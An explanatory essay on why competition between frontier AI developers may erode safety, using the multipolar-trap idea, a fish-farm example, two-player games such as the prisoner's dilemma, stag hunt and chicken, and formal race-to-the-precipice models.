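# Racing between AI developers and why cautious ones may lose to faster ones

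## The argument that cautious developers lose

Racing means building more capable AI systems as fast as possible, even if that means doing less to make them safe. The companies able to race are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the best capability of the day. People in and around the field have long worried that competition will determine how careful these companies can be. They fear that a company that takes the time to test its models and fix the problems it finds will fall behind one that doesn't, and then either copy the faster company or become irrelevant. On this view, that could happen without anyone being reckless, even if the head of every developer privately wished to go slower.

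The general form of the problem is the multipolar trap, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In a multipolar trap, several parties compete with no authority above them to call a halt, and each can gain an advantage by sacrificing a value they all share. The Moloch of the title is the ancient god to whom worshippers gave their children in exchange for victory in war, and competitors in the trap similarly give up something they value to win. Once one does so, the others must follow or drop out. When all have made the sacrifice, their relative positions are the same as before, but everyone is worse off by what they gave up.

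### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The most detailed example comes from a critique of libertarianism that Alexander later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs one, and each earns $700 a month.

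A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He now earns $999 and everyone else $699. The others notice and start to disconnect theirs too. Once four hundred farmers have disconnected, Steve makes $600, less than he made when every filter was running, and the farmers who kept theirs on make $300. The table shows how earnings fall as the lake gets more polluted, with the last two rows calculated by subtraction from the same figures.

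| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 800 | –$100 | $200 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a farmer who disconnects is $299 better off: he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own extra waste. So the filters go off one after another until the lake reaches its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single party gains by departing alone. Here that is a thousand polluters earning nothing. A lone farmer who switched his filter back on at that point would go from zero to a loss of $299 a month. An equilibrium in this sense can be a place where everybody is miserable and everybody knows what would fix it. (The two-player version of the story is the prisoner's dilemma, only one of the games that AI developers might be playing.)

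The $299 comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who acts. Steve's waste costs the other 999 farmers a total of $999, and none of that appears in his accounts.

Steve sees where this is heading and proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and people start abandoning their filters again. According to Slate Star Codex, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't run a filter.

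A multipolar trap can take the form of a tragedy of the commons, an arms race or a race to the bottom, which are all older and narrower terms. In a tragedy of the commons, competitors use up something they share. Cod fishermen off Canada kept fishing despite warnings, because a boat that held back would only have left more for the others, and the fishery collapsed. In an arms race, each side wants to be stronger than the other, so two countries that both double their armies have spent the money and gained no advantage over each other. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards step by step in response to one another, as when neighbouring governments keep undercutting each other's taxes to attract companies. The fish farms are in a tragedy of the commons. AI developers look more like parties to an arms race in capability, which may also lower safety standards.

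For AI developers, the equivalent of the $300 filter is the safety tax, which is the time, money or performance they give up to make a system safer.

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

The leading developers are three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements. Alibaba, in China, launched Qwen4-Max in the same ten days. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from those three American companies and Meta during the year, twelve of them in the six weeks to 18 November.

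The leading developers' models get nearly the same test scores. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, only at the model's maximum setting. At a more reasonable setting, the top models tie at 62. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a model score of 174 each. Judging by release dates, the leaders are weeks apart, but this is an imperfect measure because a developer can finish a model well before selling it.

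A wider gap separates these companies from the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the software founder Jamie Dborin (2026) measured how long the best open models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. The lag averaged just under five months across 18 benchmarks, with almost no trend. He got the date in his title by extending the trend line for a single index, which is a much weaker basis than the average.

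### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument that caution loses runs as follows.

1. Caution costs time.
2. Arriving first is worth much more than arriving second.
3. The harm done by haste falls largely on others.
4. No developer can rely on its rivals to hold back.

Therefore each developer either speeds up too, or rivals overtake it.

The first premise has large consequences at the pace of 2026, even though it looks almost trivial. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates the company's three model families of the year to April, July and early September. A developer on that schedule would fall a whole model family behind if it spent an extra two or three months on safety testing. Two extra weeks would have moved Anthropic's November release from the first of three releases to the last.

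Some safety work also helps a developer compete, though. Zvi found that most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were negative, largely because the model is poor at working out what its user wants, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritize making future models nicer to work with. Getting a model to do what people mean is safety work of a kind, and customers evidently want it. They have much less reason to pay for a test that looks for rare or hidden dangers, because they would never notice if it were missing. The premise that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage holds best for precautions like these tests.

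On present evidence, the second premise is the weakest of the four. Customers do move towards the best models. OpenAI found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user grew 3.5 times between 20 April and 22 November, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4 times. But this is demand for frontier models, which several companies can offer at once. Parekh put annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, so a company in second place can still earn a great deal.

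The stronger case for the premise rests on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work. If this makes a small lead compound, the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody ever catches up. Alexander imagines a single system that permanently ends all competition. Whether leads compound this way is an open question, but a company that expects the winner to take all has reason to race even if that expectation is mistaken.

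The third premise includes the word "largely" because developers bear some of the risk themselves. Steve bears a thousandth of the damage he does to the lake. If the head of an AI company thinks that haste might kill everyone, he knows that he and his family would die too, which ought to make him more careful than Steve. Yet the gains from winning go mostly to the company, while the risk falls on billions of people who never agreed to it. Somebody might accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for enormous wealth and a place in history, but everyone else would face the same risk without those rewards. One company's restraint may also do little to reduce the danger if its rivals carry on regardless, so even a frightened developer may get little safety for what it gives up.

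The fourth premise is Mike's refusal to sign. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real". He regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. This is good evidence of how at least one developer reasons, but weaker evidence that the rivals would refuse to hold back. A company with a product to sell also has an obvious interest in concluding that stopping is impossible.

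The conclusion covers two outcomes, being dragged along and being replaced, and the lake shows both. The farmer who disconnects his filter because Steve did is dragged along, but he keeps his farm. In the row of the table with 800 polluters, each polluter still makes $200 a month, while each of the 200 farmers with filters loses $100. A farmer who refuses to disconnect at that stage goes bankrupt, and presumably a polluter buys his plot, so he is replaced without ever having compromised. Replacement can change a whole population even if no individual changes its mind. In another of Alexander's examples, rats on a crowded island make art until a sect that gives up art for foraging outbreeds all the rest.

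If competition pressures cautious developers into lowering their standards, companies that stay near the top should be shortening their tests or breaking promises in response to rivals. Revenue wouldn't reveal this, because a company that has abandoned its principles may be thriving. If competition instead replaces cautious developers, customers, investors and staff should be leaving the slower company for the faster one. A developer that slowed down and kept both its standards and its position would count against the whole conclusion that cautious developers lose.

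### Are people really that selfish?

The main objection to Alexander's essay is that it assumes people are more selfish, and worse at cooperating, than they are. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, makes this objection. People cooperate with friends and family, and in experiments even prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Most dealings repeat, so cheats have to face the people they cheated. Firms that are harming each other by competing can merge, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000. The reply also cites studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, where the simple theory predicts one. According to Nintil, much of the pessimism disappears if we assume that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%.

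On the lake, that last step fails. A farmer who disconnects gains $299 and costs his neighbours $999 in total, so he will leave the filter running only if he values a neighbour's dollar at least at about 30 cents of his own. In Nintil's account, the farmers solve the problem with a contract. Each promises to run a filter, the promise binds only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. Each farmer signs because he would earn $700 with the contract and $0 without it, and the fine then makes cheating unprofitable. If one holdout demands a payment P from each of the others before he will sign, he ends up with $700 + 999P and they each end up with $700 – P, which is unfair but still leaves the lake earning $700,000 a month. The contract answers Mike, but like the King of the Lake, it depends on somebody with the power to punish.

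Alexander accepts that many traps never close. He says several things prevent this, including coordination and spare resources, but he expects technology to weaken them. Spare resources already seem scarce at the frontier. Parekh lists commitments to buy computing power worth $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, each more than ten times the company's annualised revenue. Even spread over many years, commitments that large leave the companies little room for a quarter of weak sales.

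Nintil concedes that a hostile superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would be hard to deal with by such means. That concession gives the racing argument only limited support, because it concerns the world after such a machine exists. The race to build one is between ordinary companies staffed by ordinary people, and Nintil expects cooperation to work among them.

A low opinion of human nature is not enough to support the argument, and part of the argument doesn't require one. A developer that cares about the world and believes it is more careful than its rivals has an unselfish reason to stay ahead of them. When developers distrust each other, more altruism can therefore speed up the race. Amodei's remark about authoritarian states follows this reasoning.

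The argument depends on there being no court that can enforce an agreement between developers. Developers in the United States and China share no court that could inspect their training runs and fine any that cheat, and a contract that binds only when everyone signs does little if one capable company stays out. Open-weight models are about five months behind on Dborin's average, so even a perfect pact among the three leaders would give them limited time before others reached the same point.

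The argument also assumes that restraint goes unrewarded, which Amodei disputes. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because people prefer to work for companies that have them. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice led them to choose his company, and reports that those employers then become much more interested in that practice. This is the company's own account of its influence, and the mechanism can work only for practices that outsiders can see. Where it does work, it reduces the disadvantage of being cautious.

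The argument holds only if the contest is short, or at least has a last round that matters more than all the others. Fish farmers choose every month whether to run their filters, and the threat that others will switch theirs off next month can keep each farmer's filter on this month. But if the first developer to reach some level of capability wins for good, a rival it has cheated has no later round in which to retaliate.

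## Which game AI developers are playing

The fish farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and commentators often say AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma too. When more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned in the summer of 2026 for an international way to slow development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called their employers' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

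A race can have other structures. According to *GT-HarmBench* (2026), there are 144 strategically distinct games in which two players have two choices each, and in 12 of them both players face the same payoffs. At least four of those 12 plausibly describe AI development. Which one is right matters because a remedy that works in one game can be useless or harmful in another.

### One race, three games

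Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 80% of the time. There is no risk of disaster if both are careful, but if either is fast, a disaster may leave both with nothing. A developer's expected payoff is 100 multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance of no disaster.

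Suppose winning is worth 100, and a developer that hurries while the other is careful has an 80% chance of winning. If this creates a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, the fast developer expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 and the careful one expects 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. If both hurry, they have equal chances of winning, and with a 30% risk of disaster each expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. Changing these risks can change which game the developers are playing.

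| Risk if one hurries | Risk if both hurry | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 50 each | 64 and 16 | 35 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 50% | 50 each | 48 and 12 | 25 each | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 80% | 50 each | 64 and 16 | 10 each | Chicken |

Which game a developer is in depends on its best replies to a careful rival and to a fast one. Hurrying is the better reply to a careful rival if the risk from one fast developer is below 37.5%. It is also the better reply to a fast rival, unless a second fast developer adds a lot of risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, hurrying is the better reply to both. In the stag hunt it is the better reply only to a fast rival, and in chicken only to a careful one. If the risk were 40% with one fast developer and 80% with two, hurrying would never be the better reply, and both developers would be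 careful without any agreement.

Real developers can choose how careful to be, which some models allow for, and they can respond to what their rivals do. But a model in which each developer chooses once between two options is enough to tell these games apart.

### Promises, inspections and threats

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the same games to study why states arm against each other even when none of them wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that how likely both sides are to cooperate depends on the payoffs. The same reasoning applies to the two developers.

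In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worth very little. A developer that believes its rival's promise can still get 64 instead of 50 by hurrying. Inspection doesn't solve this on its own, because confirming that the rival is careful leaves the temptation where it was. There has to be a penalty as well. A penalty of 15 for hurrying would cut the 64 to 49 and the 35 to 20, which turns the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of 20 would make careful the better choice whatever the rival did. (If the race has many rounds, the rival's next move can serve as the penalty.)

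Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, which here means being careful while the rival is fast, contributed most to the dilemma. His example is the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A wider margin makes it safer to wait and see what the other side does. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60 times in 100, at the risks in the table's first row, the payoffs would be 48 for the fast developer and 32 for the careful one, instead of 64 and 16. This would also make the game a stag hunt, without any punishment.

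The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis points out that although every hunter prefers the stag, a hunter may still leave his post because he suspects that another doesn't understand the situation, can't control himself, or distrusts a third. Voicing that suspicion makes everyone more likely to leave.

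Promises are useful here because a developer that believes its rival will be careful wants to be careful too. Inspections can work without penalties if they show whether a developer is being careful or rushing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be this type of game, which they call a trust dilemma. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because mutual restraint would be so much better than a race.

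The worked example only partly supports them. In the table's stag hunt, restraint is worth twice as much as racing, yet a developer should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will be. Being careful gains it just 2 if the rival is also careful, but loses it 13 if the rival is fast. If the risks rise to 60% and 70%, the confidence it needs falls to 28%. So weak verification may be enough when haste is extremely dangerous, but a developer whose game is close to a prisoner's dilemma needs to be nearly certain that its rival will be careful.

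Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each developer wants to go fast while the other gives way, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. A promise to be careful therefore encourages the rival to speed up. A developer gains by looking unable to stop, and Jervis lists tactics for this, such as binding oneself in advance and pretending not to understand the situation. Inspection can help the more aggressive side, because a developer that can prove it cannot slow down wins.

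Threats also work best in this game. If a developer says it will race regardless, its rival gets 16 by holding back and 10 by racing, so the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 16 by holding back and 35 by racing, so it races despite the threat. Jervis warns that when mutual defection isn't the worst outcome for the other side, coercion probably won't work in the short run, and in the long run it persuades the other side that it is dealing with an aggressor.

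If neither developer in the chicken game can make its threat credible, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to hurry 70% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 48%, compared with 20% if one of them gives way.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of relations between states, and that the enforcement of agreements also needs better models. That is a good reason not to base the terms of a treaty on a payoff table. The games are more useful for identifying what someone assumes when they call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma.

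### How bad is losing?

One such assumption, built into the worked example, is that a developer gets nothing whether it loses the race or is caught in a disaster, so it regards the two as equally bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that this attitude, expressed in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they couldn't bear to fall behind.

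Now suppose a disaster gives each developer a payoff of –100 instead of 0. With the same probabilities that produced the prisoner's dilemma, a fast developer facing a careful one now expects 44, and the careful one expects –4. If both hurry, each expects 5. If both are careful, each still expects 50, so the game is now a stag hunt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing, and it measures the harm of a catastrophe in multiples of the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, its formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if the harm is below the first threshold, and both pause if it is above the second. Between the thresholds,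 both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

The model also includes a case that has no counterpart in the table because it requires one developer to be ahead of the other. Roussel and colleagues call it Subversion. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, and the laggard responds by racing. Of their cases, this is the closest to the worry that cautious developers lose to faster ones, and the leader loses here even though it has judged its own interests correctly.

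The thresholds come from an unreviewed preprint, and nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe in units of geopolitical advantage. But the model does show that an incentive to race can't be assumed for each side, because it depends on the estimated danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* relies on the same point, since in a prisoner's dilemma, by definition, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

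People can also get the game wrong by leaving out an outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The argument "If we don't build it, they will" also omits that possibility.

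### When racing is good for everyone

Some people deny that there is a trap. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this view in a June 2023 essay of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). In the passages quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen argues that AI has no goals and won't decide to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. He sees it as a machine, no more likely to turn on its owner than a toaster is.

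If he is right and the risk is zero, two fast developers get 50 each, the same as two careful ones, so racing no longer leaves them worse off and the trap disappears. Andreessen goes further and says that delay kills people. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), says that AI can save lives "if we let it" by addressing causes of death such as car crashes and pandemics. A column from September 2026, El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, adds that harm done by an AI makes headlines, but a three-year delay in discovering a medicine is never reported as harm done by regulation.

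This is a serious argument, and the example can include it. Suppose the prize is worth 120 instead of 100 if it arrives early. With no risk, two fast developers get 60 each, while two careful ones still get 50 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Both players prefer to race, and both do better when both race, so a pact to slow down would leave them worse off.

The trap returns once the risk of disaster passes about 17%. Racing together is worth 60 times the chance of avoiding disaster, so above that risk it is worth less than the 50 from mutual caution. If early arrival doubled the prize, the break-even point would be 50%. In the race used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones, and mutual safety becomes the better policy only when the risk of losing everything exceeds about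 13%.

Another argument for racing is that going slowly adds little safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out this argument before replying to it. Researchers may need to study more capable systems, and to use their help, to learn how to make AI do what its designers intend. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research. If the risk were 25% with both developers careful and 30% with both fast, the early prize would make racing worth 42 to each developer, compared with 37.5 for care. The argument therefore depends on how much risk haste adds, which can be small even if AI is very dangerous.

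Two people could accept all the arithmetic above and still disagree about whether to slow down if one puts that extra risk at 1% and the other at 40%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two profit-seeking firms. When the hazard of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. At high levels, they no longer both race at full speed.

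Experts' estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the break-even point. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while many others put the chance lower. These figures don't show how much of the danger comes from haste, which the example requires. The example also counts only the developers' payoffs. The public doesn't share the prize for coming first, so its break-even point could be quite different.

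Some arguments against a slowdown don't depend on the risk being small. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. That gives Americans a reason to race, but China is unlikely to agree that an American victory would be good for everyone. Smaller companies object that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, who estimates that his institute's model is six months behind the best, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model at the time of a freeze would dominate the market (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). The worked example leaves out this problem because it assumes careful developers have equal odds. A laggard that would win only 10 times in 100 under joint restraint has an expected value of 10, and could reasonably prefer a dangerous race that gave it better odds.

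### When developers disagree about the risk

So far both developers have agreed on the odds of disaster. Real developers disagree, and each acts on its own estimate, so two developers in the same race can be playing different games.

Suppose a worried developer believes the risks are 40% and 50%, while an unworried one believes they are 20% and 30%. The worried developer thinks it is in a stag hunt and would be careful if its rival were, but the unworried one thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and hurries. The worried developer expects this, so it hurries too, because hurrying gives it 25 instead of 12. Reassurance won't help, because its distrust is justified, but evidence about the risks might. If the unworried developer came to accept the higher figures, it would also see a stag hunt, and a promise between them could hold.

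The worried developer does worse if it thinks the risks are 20% and 80%. It then sees a game of chicken against a rival that won't swerve, so it gives way. The unworried developer now wins 80 times in 100. If it underestimated the danger, the race has selected the developer that made the mistake. Caution can therefore lose even if nobody is selfish and the developers agree about what matters.

Overestimating the threat from a rival can do harm, and so can underestimating it. Jervis notes that between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and kept a larger army. In the 1920s, France may have fed the hostility it feared. Britain later treated Hitler as someone whose grievances were limited and could be satisfied, and its policy helped to destroy Europe.

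A developer can't rely on asking its rivals what they believe, because they have reasons not to answer candidly. In chicken, a player gains by seeming unworried. A company in the lead may gain by sounding worried, if that brings in rules that hold back the others, and the AI company Perplexity told NPR that requests for such rules deserve scepticism for this reason. Rivals' behaviour is also hard to interpret. El Espectador's column points out that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 and announced a series of new Grok models two days later. Someone whose endorsement was insincere would do that, but so would a sincere player in a prisoner's dilemma, or one in a stag hunt who didn't trust the other hunters.

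## How a single race for a prize lowers safety

The developers in these games are either careful or fast, but a real developer can test a model for one week or ten and fix some or all of the faults it finds. Competition may therefore reduce its precautions without eliminating them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small model of how far precautions fall. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later models extend the original or relax its assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism.

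### How a small lead becomes a large risk

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. This level is both the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins and the amount of speed it gives up. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse a rival's safe win is for it than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

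In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 0.5. If both were fully safe, the leader would win and get a payoff of 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.9, overtake the leader, and expect a payoff of nearly 0.9. The leader could then regain first place by cutting its own safety to slightly under 1, which barely lowers its expected payoff. The follower cuts a little more, the leader responds, and safety falls with each round.

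The cutting stops when overtaking no longer pays. Let *s* be the leader's safety. A follower that concedes expects (1 – enmity) × *s*. To overtake, it must bring its own safety just below *s* – lead, which is also roughly the payoff it can then expect. It is indifferent between the two when

*s* – lead = (1 – enmity) × *s*, which gives *s* = lead ÷ enmity.

In this example *s* is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so the leader wins, but disaster follows 80% of the time. The follower expects a payoff of 0.1 whether it concedes or overtakes. A leader can be fully safe and still win only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

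The teams finish in the same order as if both had been fully safe, but the leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.1. The leader stayed ahead by giving up most of its caution, so the model mostly describes developers being pressured into taking more risk, rather than being replaced.

The 80% figure assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so it is not a forecast. If such a team had only a 10% chance of causing one, the follower would risk little by rushing and would overtake whenever it could. The leader could then keep only as much safety as its lead covers, 0.1. Competition would remove even more of the precautions than in the 80% case, but the chance of disaster would be only 9%.

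### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 4, the most capable team can lead the least capable by up to four times as much as any team could gain by dropping every precaution.

In the no-information case, teams don't even know their own capability, so they all choose the same safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and a win is worth enmity × *s* more than a loss. The cut also adds risk in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one race in *n* with *n* equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ ÷ (enmity × *n*), so teams choose that level of safety, up to the maximum of 1.

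With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team's safety is its capability divided by 1 + enmity × (*n* – 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. With public information, every team knows the capability of all the teams, and the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when the enmity is 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas.

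| µ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Risk falls as skill matters more, because cutting corners then gains a team less ground. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to make skill matter more, since that depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for risk-taking. Risk also rises considerably with enmity between teams. With two teams, public information and a µ of 2, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 23% to 42%.

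Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race, so the leader must give up more safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can make the race safer if capabilities are private and skill matters enough, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a five-team race.

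In the model, knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger. Take two teams with a µ of 4. If capabilities are private, a team gives up some safety only when its own capability is below 1.5, so the winner is less than fully safe only if both teams are that weak, which happens 14% of the time. If capabilities are public, even a very strong leader gives up some safety when the follower is within 0.5 of it, which happens 23% of the time. A strong team that can't see its rival's capability can assume it is probably well ahead, so it has less reason to give up safety than a team that sees a rival just behind it.

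This doesn't hold when µ is 0.5. Private information is then worse than public, because even the strongest team can't be sure that it has a lead, so it never chooses a safety level above a third. If capabilities are public, a team that sees it is ahead by 0.25 can choose a safety level of 0.5.

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. By late 2026, the leading developers' models were getting nearly the same scores on public tests, which looks more like the public information case with a small lead. But these scores cover only models that companies have released, so they don't show what companies are training or how hard the remaining steps will be.

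Hiding capabilities would be a risky remedy even if it were possible. Secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, and so harder to reach the agreements that could take teams out of the race.

### When the best team doesn't always win

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its model has a setting called decisiveness, which is how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 65% of the time when decisiveness is 6, and 99% of the time when it is 50.

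More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because developers gain little by cutting corners if luck is likely to settle the result. Learning each other's positions can show two states that they are close, which makes them reckless, or that they are far apart, which relaxes them. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted. Whether AI developers should want to know less about each other depends on how predictable progress is. If more computing power reliably produces a better model, the race is probably decisive.

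Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with races from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Public information might have calmed that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 intensified a race by showing the Americans that they were narrowly behind. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then revived a delayed satellite programme. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model, and neither measures how much safety anyone gave up.

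The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losing teams also run dangerous tests, each team gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, because the risk also depends on what its rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes the race more dangerous. When both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.5, states that don't know their capabilities choose a quarter less safety, unless they have enough margin to stay fully safe.

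### When the loser shares the disaster

In the 2013 model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that such a disaster needn't kill anybody. An accident that led governments to ban the technology could eliminate the prize for every company.

A shared danger can make teams less careful, because it gives the follower less to lose by overtaking. In the example with a lead of 0.1, a follower that concedes still has an 80% chance of suffering the leader's disaster. If a disaster harmed only the team that caused it, and the other team still got the 0.5 it would get from a rival's safe win, the follower would overtake only if it could do so with a safety above 0.5. The leader could then choose a safety of 0.6, and the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 40%.

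Like the careful-or-fast games, the model leaves out the public's payoffs. It also excludes enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### When teams can wait

The teams in the 2013 model choose once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. States gain knowledge partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. A state can also deploy a weaker version that it understands well, which is safer but less likely to win.

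In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a larger lead can reduce safety. A laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing gambles on technology it barely understands, because otherwise it will probably lose, and it becomes more careful if it draws level. The leader in the 2013 model never faces such a gamble, because it can always match a rival's cut in safety and win.

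Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples with low enmity, neither state ever deploys its most powerful version if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Research that reduced the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk, although a large enough reduction would still lower it. Reducing enmity never makes things worse in their model.

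The states here respond to each other's technical progress, but Stafford and colleagues left out strategies in which one state punishes another for past haste. (The firms modelled by Fudenberg and Koh also adjust their pace as the race goes on.)

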